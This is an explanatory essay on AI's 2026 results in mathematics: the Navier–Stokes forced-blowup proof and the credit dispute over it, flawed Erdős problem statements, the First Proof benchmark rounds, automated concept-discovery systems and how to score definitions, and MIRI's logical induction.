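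| D | A repeating pattern | Any smooth repeating force that fades over time | The same as C |

A and C could both be true if a breakdown always needs an outside force. One person could then prove that unforced flows stay smooth and another that forced flows can break down, and both would have solved the official problem. A and C can't both be false, because if A is false, some flow breaks down without a force, and C is then true because zero counts as a smooth force.

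### What OpenAI's system proved

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves statement C of the Clay problem, and statement D follows from the same construction. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it in a bounded region. The fluid's speed becomes infinite at t = 1, while its energy stays bounded.

The proof starts with the flow and works out the force afterwards. One can put any incompressible flow into the equations and define the outside force as whatever is left over, so the equations hold. But a flow whose speed becomes infinite usually requires an infinite force, which C rules out. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the separate terms can become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

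The flow is a spinning column of fluid that narrows as fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the column's radius shrinks like √τ and the fluid's speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ. When τ has fallen to a trillionth of its starting value, the radius is about a millionth of what it was and the speed is about a million times greater. The energy in the column still falls, because the column's volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

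The leftover force would become infinite where the column meets the calmer fluid around it, so the construction adds rings of small ripples there. A tiny smooth force starts each ripple, which then grows by drawing energy from differences in speed within the surrounding flow. The ripples redistribute momentum by the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part of the leftover force, and further corrections remove the remaining errors.

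According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began the work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved. People gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, and also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that these equations can break down without an outside force.

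OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

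### Why the force matters

OpenAI's flow starts from rest, so it needs a force to get moving. The force keeps starting new ripples, on ever smaller scales, as the singularity approaches, so the proof doesn't show what the fluid would do if left alone. If the force stopped at some moment before the singularity, the flow at that moment would be a smooth start from which the fluid reaches infinite speed by itself, and A would be false.

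Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts state the problem without an outside force, assuming that a force doesn't affect whether a singularity can form. The article predicted that some mathematicians would call the proof a loophole. Fefferman had a similar concern about earlier results on the Euler equations for fluid inside a cylinder. He told Quanta Magazine that such a fluid can form a singularity because of the boundary, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A singularity could likewise be attributed to an outside force rather than to the fluid itself.

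However, requiring the force to be smooth is a real restriction. If a cart has friction proportional to its speed, a push of limited strength can never give it infinite speed, however the push varies. But a fluid's motion can amplify itself, and OpenAI's proof shows that this is enough to produce infinite speed with only a limited push. Fefferman also chose to include C, and he told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". C is a legitimate statement of the problem, but proving it answers less of what people wanted to know than proving or disproving A would.

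### The result without a force

On 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes singularity with no outside force. Understanding AI calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. If the flow meets Fefferman's conditions in all of space, it disproves statement A and, with the force set to zero, proves statement C, whereas OpenAI's proof of C doesn't settle A.

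In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as one of the expected paths to such a result. The first step is to compute an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. The equations allow each repetition to be half the size of the last and move twice as fast, so it takes a quarter as long. If the first takes one second, the next takes 1/4 of a second and the one after that 1/16. Infinitely many repetitions, each doubling the speed, therefore fit into 4/3 seconds.

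The second step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. As a simple analogy, take the equation x² = 2. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so an exact solution must lie between 1.414 and 1.415. For a fluid, the corresponding argument has to control errors in the whole flow.

This result is less settled than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It has a Lean formalization, but Tao thinks the paper still needs work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof in the 79-page paper depends on. No one outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matched the real problem, either.

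### Where the ideas came from

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the idea of using an outside force to look for a singularity. According to Quanta Magazine, the work grew out of methods in Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Most other researchers at the time followed Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who simulated a flow on a computer and then accounted for every possible error. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, but their force wasn't smooth.

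Tao (2026) explains the strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. One starts with a smooth flow and its leftover force, adds a much finer ripple that makes the flow more extreme but barely changes the force, and repeats this with finer and finer ripples. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so a ripple can start tiny and still dominate just before the singularity.

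After infinitely many rounds the flow has a singularity, but the total force may no longer be smooth. Suppose the first correction to the force has height 1/2 and wavelength 1/4, the second has height 1/4 and wavelength 1/16, and so on. The heights add up to only 1, but the slopes of the corrections grow without limit.

In August 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, working with several language models, overcame this difficulty for the Euler equations. Buckmaster credited the central ideas to the Spanish mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Buckmaster also wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

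Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes used a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. In both, the larger flow amplifies ripples that begin almost at zero. In the strategy Tao describes, the ripples have almost no effect on the larger flow, but in OpenAI's proof they carry the momentum that makes the larger flow possible. According to OpenAI's paper, this use of ripples is central to earlier work on the Euler equations by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi.

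The paper's reference list doesn't include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* cites several of their papers and notes that they also used one layer of the flow to amplify a finer one. This matters because OpenAI gave the Euler result to the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

The dispute over credit is partly about how the idea of using a force reached those agents. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to this approach after hearing about his work with Alpöge. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

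Even if the agents thought of the approach independently, people had thought of it first, and the agents knew from statement C that a force was allowed. The AI systems' main contribution was to make the force smooth, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not done for the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations. This was a major advance, and OpenAI's column with its rings of ripples may be useful elsewhere. But so far it looks more like an ingenious construction built on earlier ideas than a new concept.

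Fefferman had written that the problem would probably need "some deep, new ideas". For the version with a force, two people found the best candidate for such an idea without using AI. Less is clear about the version without a force, because mathematicians have had little time to study the proof. Tao described the proof's strategy as an expected one, which suggests that the difficulty lay mostly in carrying it out.

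### Erdős problems with a missing condition

Fefferman allowed a force deliberately, but sometimes a statement has an easy answer because someone left out a condition, as happened with Problem #124 on Thomas Bloom's website. The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and the other bases have similar lists. Can one make every sufficiently large number by adding powers from these lists, using each entry at most once?

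In the problem, the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

If the lists include 1, a short argument shows that the answer is yes. Suppose we go through all the powers in increasing order, and M is the next one. For each base d, let d^e be its first power that is at least M. The smaller powers of d add up to (d^e − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the powers smaller than M total at least M − 1. If sums of the earlier powers already give every number up to their total, including M extends the range without leaving a gap. Since the process starts with 1, we can make every positive whole number.

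In late 2025 Harmonic's system Aristotle proved this version in Lean. But Erdős and three colleagues had also asked a harder question, which excludes 1 and all powers below a chosen point, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Erdős left out the restriction on the powers when he repeated the problem elsewhere.

Removing 1 from the lists breaks the argument. Each base's total falls by 1, so with three bases the smaller powers are only guaranteed to add up to M − 4, and there may be a gap before M. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, the sums no longer include 5 or 8. Proving that the gaps eventually stop requires knowing how often powers of different bases nearly coincide, which is a much harder question. This version was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared.

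An early wording of Problem #728 had a similar fault. The problem asks for numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 5! means 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. The sum a + b must also exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. The early wording required a and b to be at least a certain fraction of n but set no upper limit. Choosing a = n then makes both products equal to n! × b!, so one always divides the other. The version that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later proved rules out this answer by also requiring a and b to stay below a fixed fraction of n.

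Lean could correctly accept a proof of either version of these problems, because it checks the proof against whatever statement it is given. Whether 1 counts as a power and whether a can equal n are small decisions about definitions, and the Navier–Stokes problem requires larger ones about energy and force. Tao wrote in September that solving such problems is only a proxy for understanding the mathematics, and it is a poor proxy when the statement is badly chosen.

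People who maintain collections of open problems can reply that such mistakes do little lasting harm and that AI helps find them. This is true of #124, where few people had noticed the missing condition until Aristotle's short proof drew attention to it. The gap in the Navier–Stokes problem didn't last long either. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their result without a force 73 days after OpenAI published its proof.

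But in both cases people had already written down the question they wanted answered. Erdős and his colleagues had published the harder form of #124, and statement A had been on the Clay Institute's list since 2000. The mistake in #124 was easy to notice because the proof was so short. By contrast, OpenAI's proof of C is more than 160 pages long, so a statement can miss the intended question and still be very hard to prove. AI systems may learn to compare a statement with the papers it came from and suggest the missing condition, but neither Aristotle nor OpenAI's agents had to do this to produce their proofs.

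## Experiments on research lemmas and on inventing concepts

Most AI results in mathematics from 2026 come from companies that chose which successes to announce. An experiment can avoid this selection bias if the people running it choose the problems and set the rules beforehand, and report the failures too. Mathematicians have run good experiments of this kind to test whether AI can prove results that are already stated. Far fewer people have tested whether a program can form a useful concept, and they have mostly used small, specialised systems.

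### The first round of First Proof

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on lemmas that mathematicians have proved but not published, so the proofs can't have been in any model's training data. In February 2026 its team of mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them.

Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that the best public models had solved two of the ten problems in the team's own tests. During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians linked several models together to check one another's work for mistakes, but this solved only one more. OpenAI appeared to have five correct proofs and Google DeepMind six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Each company solved problems the other had not, and together they at least partly solved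 eight.

The gap between public and internal systems, three against eight, looks large, but its cause can't be determined from the round. The companies may have used better models or better software around them, or people may have helped. Google said that nobody had intervened. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as describing "limited human supervision" in which people sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, a kind of help the rules forbade.

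The team also didn't grade the answers formally. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, told The Washington Post that AI had solved about six to eight problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with some crucial mistakes buried in tedious calculations.

### The second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which ended in June 2026. In this round, the team ran every test itself. Mathematicians contributed problems that they could solve with a proof of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find. The organisers tried the problems on several public models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. They then gave four systems one attempt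 at each of the ten remaining problems, with a limit of 24 hours.

Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two specialists read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

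| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one fixed prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | About $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at "six or seven". ProofCouncil would probably have passed a seventh problem, but a technical error left it without an answer to one that its main model solved alone. Technical faults also disrupted the Princeton run. The UCLA system passed the same five problems as the single prompt but cost about 41 times as much.

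The second round included only public systems, so it doesn't show how far ahead internal ones are. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal model. The seven passes in June, compared with three solutions in February, suggest that public systems had improved, but the problems were different and the grading was stricter.

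### Which ideas the systems found

The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had proved how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. For the problem, he changed the setting so that his theorem no longer applied directly. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof to the new setting, and some of their answers copied his labels without crediting him. Schwartz had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own, but none of the systems produced one.

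Problem 4, in geometry, required a new way to distinguish two similar questions, and every system failed. One answer contained some of Larry Guth's ideas but not the most novel one. Another cited a theorem equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which doesn't contain it.

These two cases fit the view that AI systems adapt known ideas and struggle when they need a new one, but Problems 5 and 6 fit it less well. Three mathematicians spent four to five weeks on Problem 5, which concerns a randomly disturbed equation. ProofCouncil found a different proof with a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy described their argument for Problem 6 as rather novel and the product of four to five months' serious effort. Two systems also solved the problem. A referee wrote that ChatGPT's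 proof followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The concepts that helped Greene and McCoy find their proof may therefore be unnecessary for writing one down, and perhaps even for finding one.

Problem 7 shows most clearly the difference between making a definition and working out its consequences. It concerns strings of letters and their inverses that cancel completely, as a b b⁻¹ a⁻¹ does. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a shape for each such string. Roughly, the shape has a point for every way of joining cancelling letters with arcs that don't cross, an edge for every drawing with one crossing, a square for every drawing with two, and so on. The problem was whether the shape can always shrink to a single point. All four systems found a string for which it can't, and ProofCouncil showed that the shape for its string was a sphere.

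Sarkar had written beforehand that the definition was the novel part, and that the shape's properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood it. His group had found its own counterexample within a few hours. So the systems could work with a concept that was new to them, but Sarkar and his colleagues had already come up with the definition.

Ten problems are too few to show a reliable pattern. The eight-page limit also excluded any problem whose solution requires a long new theory, so the round tested medium-sized steps. It used models from spring 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

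An open problem may not have a short proof. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of September 2026 contains 68 open problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two in the run with a fixed budget. Nobody knows how many of the other 66 can be solved with existing methods, so the low success rate doesn't show that the model failed because it lacked new concepts. Like First Proof, the set consists entirely of stated problems.

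### Why it is hard to test for new definitions

Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems. But they write that they "do not have concrete proposals" for an experiment to measure whether AI systems can do this, so both rounds tested only proofs.

Problem 7 would be difficult to turn into such an experiment. The organisers would hide Sarkar's shape, describe the larger project for which he needed it, and ask each system to propose something worth defining. Referees could not simply compare the proposals with Sarkar's definition, because a different one might work as well or better, so they would have to explore the consequences of each. The First Proof referees met for two days to grade 39 proofs, which would not be nearly enough time to assess 39 new concepts. Some useful proposals would also look pointless because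 nobody would yet have encountered the problems they help with.

Testing a model on historical concepts avoids the wait, since mathematicians already know which ones succeeded. But a language model trained on modern textbooks can repeat the many accounts of groups and homology in its training data. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest training a model only on mathematics written before a cutoff date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. For homology, the cutoff would have to be in the 19th century, and far less text survives from then than developers use to train a current model.

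Another way to keep the answer out is to use a program that has not been trained on any mathematics and starts from a small vocabulary. But the person who chooses the vocabulary may supply part of the answer, and people have argued about this since the first such programs.

### AM and HR

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging which were interesting. It had no concept of number at first, but it arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes. It also produced the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though it couldn't prove this or anything else.

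In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published descriptions of AM didn't match the program, and that some of its rules were too specialised to count as general methods of discovery. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown pointed out that AM also got help from Lisp, the language in which it stored its concepts as short programs. A small change to a mathematical program in Lisp often gives another program that makes mathematical sense, so some of AM's apparent skill at finding good concepts came from the language.

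Simon Colton's program HR, begun in the late 1990s, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of general operations. Starting from the concept of a divisor, it counted each number's divisors and then collected the numbers divisible by that count. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton called such numbers refactorable.

The concept leads to a theorem that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. If n is refactorable, its number of divisors divides n, so when n is odd, that number is odd too. Each divisor d pairs with n/d, so the number of divisors can be odd only if some d equals n/d, which makes n a square.

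It later turned out that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name. HR had reached a concept that people also found worth naming. Colton hadn't programmed the concept in, but he had written HR's rules for what counted as interesting.

### A system that looked for the Euler characteristic

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted their 2026 system to develop such preferences by learning. They asked it to formulate and connect two definitions of the Euler characteristic, V − E + F and b₀ − b₁ + b₂, without being given either one.

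The system received a collection of surfaces cut into triangles. The first experiment used spheres and tori, which are shaped like ring doughnuts. Later experiments added Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with no inside or outside, and surfaces in several pieces. Two tables of numbers describe each surface, one recording which vertices each edge joins and the other which edges surround each triangle.

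The system saw only the tables' dimensions, ranks and nullities. The rank of a table is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. Two small surfaces, chosen here for illustration, have these values:

| Quantity | Tetrahedron | Torus with 7 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices, edges, triangles | 4, 6, 4 | 7, 21, 14 |
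| Rank and nullity of the first table | 3 and 3 | 6 and 15 |
| Rank and nullity of the second table | 3 and 1 | 13 and 1 |

To find b₁, the system has to try subtracting the second table's rank from the first table's nullity, which gives 3 − 3 = 0 for the tetrahedron and 15 − 13 = 2 for the torus. To find V − E + F, it has to combine the tables' dimensions, which gives 2 for the tetrahedron and 0 for the torus.

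Two programs, called agents, learn by trial and error. Each round goes as follows:

1. A sceptical agent decides how much weight each surface receives, which can hide some surfaces altogether.
2. A conjecturing agent chooses the settings for a formula search, such as which symbols to favour.
3. The search finds equations that fit particular groups of surfaces, then joins them into a statement using "and", "not" and "implies".
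4. A fixed translation program writes the statement in Lean, and a prover tries to prove it from basic facts of linear algebra.
5. If the prover succeeds and the statement isn't trivial, the round ends. The conjecturing agent gets its largest reward and the sceptical agent an equal penalty. Otherwise they try again, up to 50 times.

The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements. Neither agent gets a reward for using V − E + F or b₁ as such.

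One statement the system found and proved is that if the first table's nullity plus 1 equals the number of triangles, then V − E + F is not 0. For the tetrahedron, 3 + 1 = 4, which is the number of triangles, and V − E + F = 2. For the torus, 15 + 1 = 16, but there are 14 triangles, so the statement does not apply. On connected surfaces like these, the condition is equivalent to b₁ = 0, so the statement connects the two definitions.

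In an experiment that included surfaces in several pieces, the system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. For example, all four quantities are 2 for a sphere beside a torus. This result follows from the equation V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which is not among the nine notable statements that Aggarwal and colleagues list.

### What the comparisons show

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed or altered. On spheres and tori, the results were:

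| Version | Statements with V − E + F | Statements with b₁ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for a proof | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise in the proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Formula search with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula search alone produced 750 statements without finding either concept, so learning helped. When proofs were rewarded, V − E + F appeared about as often as before, but b₁ appeared more often and the concepts made up a larger share of what the system proved. Only the full system connected the two definitions in this experiment. This supports Lakatos's view that attempts at proof shape concepts, although the numbers are small (5.7% of the full system's 410 statements is about 23).

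A language model's prior knowledge of the answer doesn't seem to explain the results. The conjecturing agent isn't a language model, and runs that used one as the prover had similar results to runs that used a prewritten proof method.

The choice of data is a more serious concern, because describing a surface by tables and looking at their ranks and nullities was a large part of the historical breakthrough. Given those quantities, computing b₁ takes one subtraction. In the first experiment, the prover could also assume that b₀ and b₂ were 1. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the historical insight is hard to control for entirely, but reply that the tables are the natural way to present the data today and that the formula search failed with the same inputs.

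This reply shows that the remaining step wasn't trivial for the search, but not how much of the discovery depended on giving the program the ranks and nullities. Someone could test this by hiding them among dozens of irrelevant quantities, or by removing them and letting the program try to invent them, but none of the reported comparisons does either.

People also had to pick b₁ out of the 522 different building blocks that the full system generated for its statements. Aggarwal and colleagues could recognise it because they knew what they were looking for, but in a new field nobody would know which building blocks to keep.

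### Learning what is interesting

In 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced Fermat, a system that addresses this selection problem. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Fermat can introduce a definition or a conjecture, or use an existing program to search for a proof. A separate measure scores how interesting each new item is. People wrote HR's measures by hand, whereas Fermat's comes from an evolutionary search much like the one behind AlphaEvolve.

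The search favours measures that help Fermat reproduce items from a list of goals set in advance. So far Fermat has worked on arithmetic and other elementary topics. The list gives the search a checkable target, but it also steers Fermat toward what people already know to be worthwhile. A measure learned this way might transfer to unfamiliar mathematics, as a student's taste does, but only a trial there would show whether it does.

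### How to score a definition

One can also score a definition by how much it shortens existing proofs, which doesn't require a list of known answers. Barkeshli and colleagues give a formula for this from work on finding repeated patterns in programs. The score is the total length before adding the definition, minus the length of the definition, minus the total length after rewriting everything with it.

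Two chessboard problems show how this works. Number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, and add this definition:

*A square is white if its row and column numbers have an even sum, and black if they have an odd sum.*

Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one white square and one black square, so dominoes always cover equal numbers of each. Opposite corners are the same color, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other.

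A knight also cannot start in one corner of a chessboard, visit every square exactly once and finish in the opposite corner. Each move takes it to a square of the other color, and visiting the other 63 squares takes 63 moves. Because 63 is odd, the knight must finish on a different color from the one it started on, but opposite corners are the same color.

Without the definition, "white" becomes the nine-word phrase "whose row and column numbers have an even sum", and "black" also grows by eight words. Each proof uses each word once, so the definition saves 16 words per proof, but it is itself 22 words long. Its score is 16 − 22 = −6 with only the domino proof and 32 − 22 = 10 with both proofs, because a definition has to be reused to save more words than it adds.

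Definitions can shorten proofs enormously in a large library. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that the longest proof in Mathlib as of October 2025 would grow from about 600 lines to about 10^104 if written out in Lean's basic terms. But each definition also gives a program searching for a proof another option to consider at every step, a drawback that word counts don't measure.

Other scores measure what a concept leads to later. Barkeshli and colleagues propose that a newly discovered concept should either help solve an open problem or open up new directions in which people often use it, which could be measured by tracking citations. One could also count the new conjectures a concept leads to, though a program can generate any number of dull ones.

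### Ten criteria for automated discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues set ten criteria for a system that makes mathematical discoveries on its own. It should work in a language that can express new concepts, and produce proofs that others can verify. It should propose and prove theorems, propose definitions, and recognise when a theorem is new, meaning that it does not follow easily from what the system already knows. It should select a few of its discoveries, give reasons for choosing them, and develop a research program. There should be independent evidence that it chose well. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it should keep finding more without limit.

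They know of no system that has passed this last test. In April 2026 they also wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI discovering mathematics on its own outside highly constrained domains. The unit distance proof, which appeared a month later, weakens that claim but meets only some of the criteria, because Erdős posed the question.

Even applying the criteria requires judgement. Barkeshli and colleagues had three AI models rate five systems. The models disagreed on whether AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions: Claude Opus 4.6 answered no, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro answered partly. All three answered yes for Fermat, another of the five systems.

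### Whether finding definitions is another search with a target

If a program can compute a good score for definitions, finding good ones becomes much like finding large cap sets. FunSearch needed a way to compare candidate sets, but no advance description of the 512-point set it found. A program could likewise propose definitions, rewrite a library with each one, and keep those that shorten the library most. The search time grows exponentially with the size of a definition, but good definitions are often short, and each can build on earlier ones. A long series of small searches might therefore reach a concept that no single search could. On this view, AI systems have produced few new definitions because their developers reward proofs, and rewarding good definitions could lead to more of them.

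The weak point is the score, which measures how much text a definition saves in existing proofs. Much of a definition's value lies in helping someone find a proof at all. In the chessboard proofs, one could instead define a square's coordinates as its row and column numbers. This definition takes nine words and saves three words in each of four places, so it scores 12 − 9 = 3, but it is only an abbreviation and helps nobody solve either problem. Colouring the squares makes both problems easy, yet it scores only seven words more.

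A better score would compare how quickly a prover solves unfamiliar problems with and without the definition. This is possible in principle, and it would give the colouring a high score and probably give the abbreviation no credit. But it would measure how useful a definition is to a particular prover. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different concepts useful, and they imagine a superhuman system for which two pages would be enough to explain Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Definitions that work very well for such a system might be useless to people.

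Someone also has to choose the problems used to measure speed, and some definitions matter because they make a new kind of problem possible. Turing's machines would have lengthened the proofs that logicians already had in 1935 about special cases of Hilbert's decision problem. If his definition had been scored on those proofs, it would have been rejected a year before he used it to settle the general question. Barkeshli and colleagues themselves say that how to reward a system for creating abstractions is an open research problem.

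## Agent foundations, where the right formal statement is missing

Researchers in agent foundations try to define precisely what it means to be an agent, to reason under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows), or, for an AI system, to accept correction. They usually start with an informal idea of good behaviour and no agreed way to state it formally, so a prover has nothing to prove until someone proposes a definition. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have worked on three questions of this kind, with very different results.

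### What counts as a good probability for an unproved statement

Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs are 2 apart. Zhang's theorem seems to make the conjecture more likely. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues ask how much more likely.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation that one hasn't done. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that this digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. The rules suit only a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows. People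 had recognised this problem by 1950.

In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues write that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Earlier writers had listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of them. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. If it knows that two claims exclude each other, the probabilities it assigns them should total at most 100%, even before it can settle either one.

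No method can have all 17 properties. For example, no computable method can have beliefs that become fully consistent in the limit and also approach certainty in every general statement whose instances all turn out to be true. So the list couldn't serve as a definition, and someone had to decide which properties to give up.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' definition treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence is a stock that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means that the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For instance, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

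Traders buy and sell at these prices, each following a rule that produces an order each day from the history of prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute its rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level, however the unsettled sentences turn out, and can grow without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is the $4.50 it spent on the first nine shares. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining 50 cents a day.

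The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets it a logical inductor.

Many of the properties on the list follow by similar arguments. For example, if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must settle down.

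More surprisingly, the market can learn to give high prices to sentences that are easy to write down but slow to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and takes far longer to run on each new input. For any particular input n, one can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, though this might take centuries. Yet the price on day n of the sentence about input n approaches $1 as n grows. If these prices kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar.

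### Choices inside the definition

Small changes to the definition would have ruined it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's older argument for the laws of probability depends on whether a bookmaker could offer someone a set of bets that is certain to lose. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the other person doesn't can always do this, so the argument again requires a reasoner who knows everything. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by limiting the traders' computing time. A tighter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner, and they say they chose theirs partly for mathematical convenience.

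They also had to decide how to value shares in sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two sets must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. A definition that counted only shares in proved sentences would leave out this profit, and the market could go on mispricing A and B.

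The third choice concerns the sentence "My price in this market is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price, so no market could satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's order to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

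With this restriction, "Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every process that publishes theorems. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

### What a proof checker could have done

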